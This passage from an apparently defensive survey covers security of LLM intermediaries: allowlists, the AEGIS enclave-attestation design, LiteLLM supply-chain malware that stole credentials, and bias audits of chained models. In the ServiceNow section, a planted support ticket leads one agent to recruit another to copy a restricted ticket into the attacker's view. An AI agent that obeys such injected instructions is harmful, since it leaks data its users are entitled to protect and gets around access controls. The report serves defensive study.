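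By contrast, Liu and colleagues' allowlist blocked every attack in a test with artificial examples and falsely flagged 1% of harmless commands, according to Crosley. The results probably differ because the attacks in Liu and colleagues' test used an unapproved address or package, while a quarter of the actions in the study by Fu and colleagues inserted faulty code, which needs neither. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker use an approved address, their allowlist also failed every time. An allowlist could not help at the bank, because changing "approve" to "refuse" would involve no command.

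### Running the intermediary in attested hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose AEGIS, a design that prevents an intermediary's operator from reading or changing the traffic. The part of the service that handles readable text runs in an enclave, a hardware-protected area that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Accounts, billing and other functions run outside the enclave.

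1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The customer checks it, builds the program and records a fingerprint of the result.
2. At the start of a session, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the code that is running.
3. The customer's software compares the two fingerprints and sends the request only if they match.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to an address on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged.

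The check has to come before the customer sends anything, because a later check could only reveal that the operator had read the request, not prevent it.

| What the operator might try | Result with AEGIS |
|---|---|
| Change a command or package name | Blocked |
| Wait for a trigger before changing anything | Blocked |
| Copy credentials from the conversation | Blocked |
| Change the model named in the request | Blocked |
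| Redirect the request to its own server | Blocked |
| Make a request fail | Possible, but the customer can tell |
| Observe the length and timing of messages | Possible |
| Restore old usage records | Possible |

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, versus 3.7 for the same program outside an enclave. For a four-megabyte request, the delay was 183 milliseconds. Both delays are small compared with a model call that takes about a second.

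Customers would still have to trust the model provider, the hardware maker, the authorities that issue web certificates and their own check of the code. They need to read only 851 lines of it. In a small test, Claude Code found all ten faults the researchers planted in those lines, and Codex found eight. The design also assumes that nobody can extract data from the enclave by physical means or by observing the processor, but researchers have done so on some hardware. Message lengths and timing can also reveal information, sometimes enough for an observer to reconstruct part of a text.

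AEGIS suits a service that only forwards requests. A router that judges difficulty from the text, or an aggregator that merges answers, would have to read the traffic. The customer would have to run such a component or accept a larger enclave program that is harder to check. Xie and colleagues connected AEGIS to OpenRouter, among other services. OpenRouter is also an intermediary and could still read every request it received. The prototype cannot yet require attestation from the next intermediary.

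Model providers could also sign their answers so that customers could detect changes. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider doing this for tool calls. Signatures would not stop an intermediary from copying secrets in a request.

### A demonstration at ServiceNow and two attacks on LiteLLM

The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security-software company AppOmni had shown how one agent could recruit another for an attack in Now Assist, the AI assistant of the business-software company ServiceNow. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created an account that could open support tickets but not read other people's. Costello used it to write a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the text of a restricted ticket, with help from other agents if needed.

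When an administrator triggered the prompt injection, an agent meant only to categorise tickets invoked another that could edit records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the low-level account could read it. Both agents had the administrator's access rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. Agents deployed to the same assistant could find and recruit each other by default, but the attack also required tools that could act without human approval. AppOmni reports no theft from a real customer, and the AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident. The finding concerns agents that can share one underlying model, so it does not show that combining different models adds risk.

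Attackers have targeted LiteLLM, free software that organisations can use to run their own intermediary, at least twice in 2026. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code was designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them to an outside server. LiteLLM says the versions were online for about 40 minutes, but the times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) imply about three hours. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official container image.

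The second attack began with a mistake in May, when LiteLLM published a master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that an attacker used the key on 10 October to take control of the company's code repositories and published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week.

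The malicious version was online for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen credentials could reach. The malware used Python's startup process to run whenever any Python program started, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, so the damage could extend beyond LiteLLM itself.

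These were real attacks, but the number of victims is uncertain. Download counts may overstate it because automated systems may download a package many times. When Martin reported on the October release, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from it. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives the number of organisations whose credentials the earlier releases may have exposed, not the number with confirmed thefts.

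None of these reports describes attackers changing a model's answers, though control of an intermediary's software could have allowed it. If the bank ran its own intermediary, it would not need to trust an outside operator, but it would still have to protect the software and the credentials stored there.

### Social bias in deployed systems

None of these field studies measured social bias, and the experiments on bias described earlier used systems that researchers had built or simulated. No study described so far isolates the effect of chaining in a deployed hiring or credit system, so the size of any amplification there remains unknown.

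Comparing approval rates between groups would not be enough to measure bias amplification. If a bank approved 70% of one group's applications and 62% of another's, the gap could come from the applicants' finances, the first model, the router or a later stage. Comparing applications that passed through one model with those that passed through several could also mislead, because the router may have sent the harder applications to the longer chain.

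An audit would need:

- the input and output of every stage, with the model version, the instructions and the router's choice
- pairs of files that differ in only one detail
- decisions on the same pairs from a single model with comparable instructions
- repeated runs of identical files
- information about applicants' social groups and, where possible, whether they later repaid their loans.

The auditor could then replace one stage at a time. For example, giving the assessors the baker's whole file instead of the summary would show how much of the bias came from summarising.

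Such an audit would have to be large. Suppose that mentioning parental leave raises the refusal rate by 4 percentage points with one model and by 6 with the chain, an amplification factor of 1.5. Suppose also that it changes the decision on 10% of files in each system, in either direction, and that these changes are unrelated. The difference between the two systems' changes then has a variance of about 0.195 per pair. For an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference at the usual 5% threshold, the auditor would need

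$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.195}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

pairs. Running both files of each pair through both systems would take about 15,000 runs, before any repeats. Fewer would do if the two systems tended to change their decisions on the same files.

An auditor comparing two systems should test them on the same days, since Wu and colleagues found that a service's answers can change within weeks. An outsider who saw only final decisions could measure the bias of the whole system but could not trace it to a particular stage. Even a bank's own records might list the wrong models if the bank accessed them through an intermediary.
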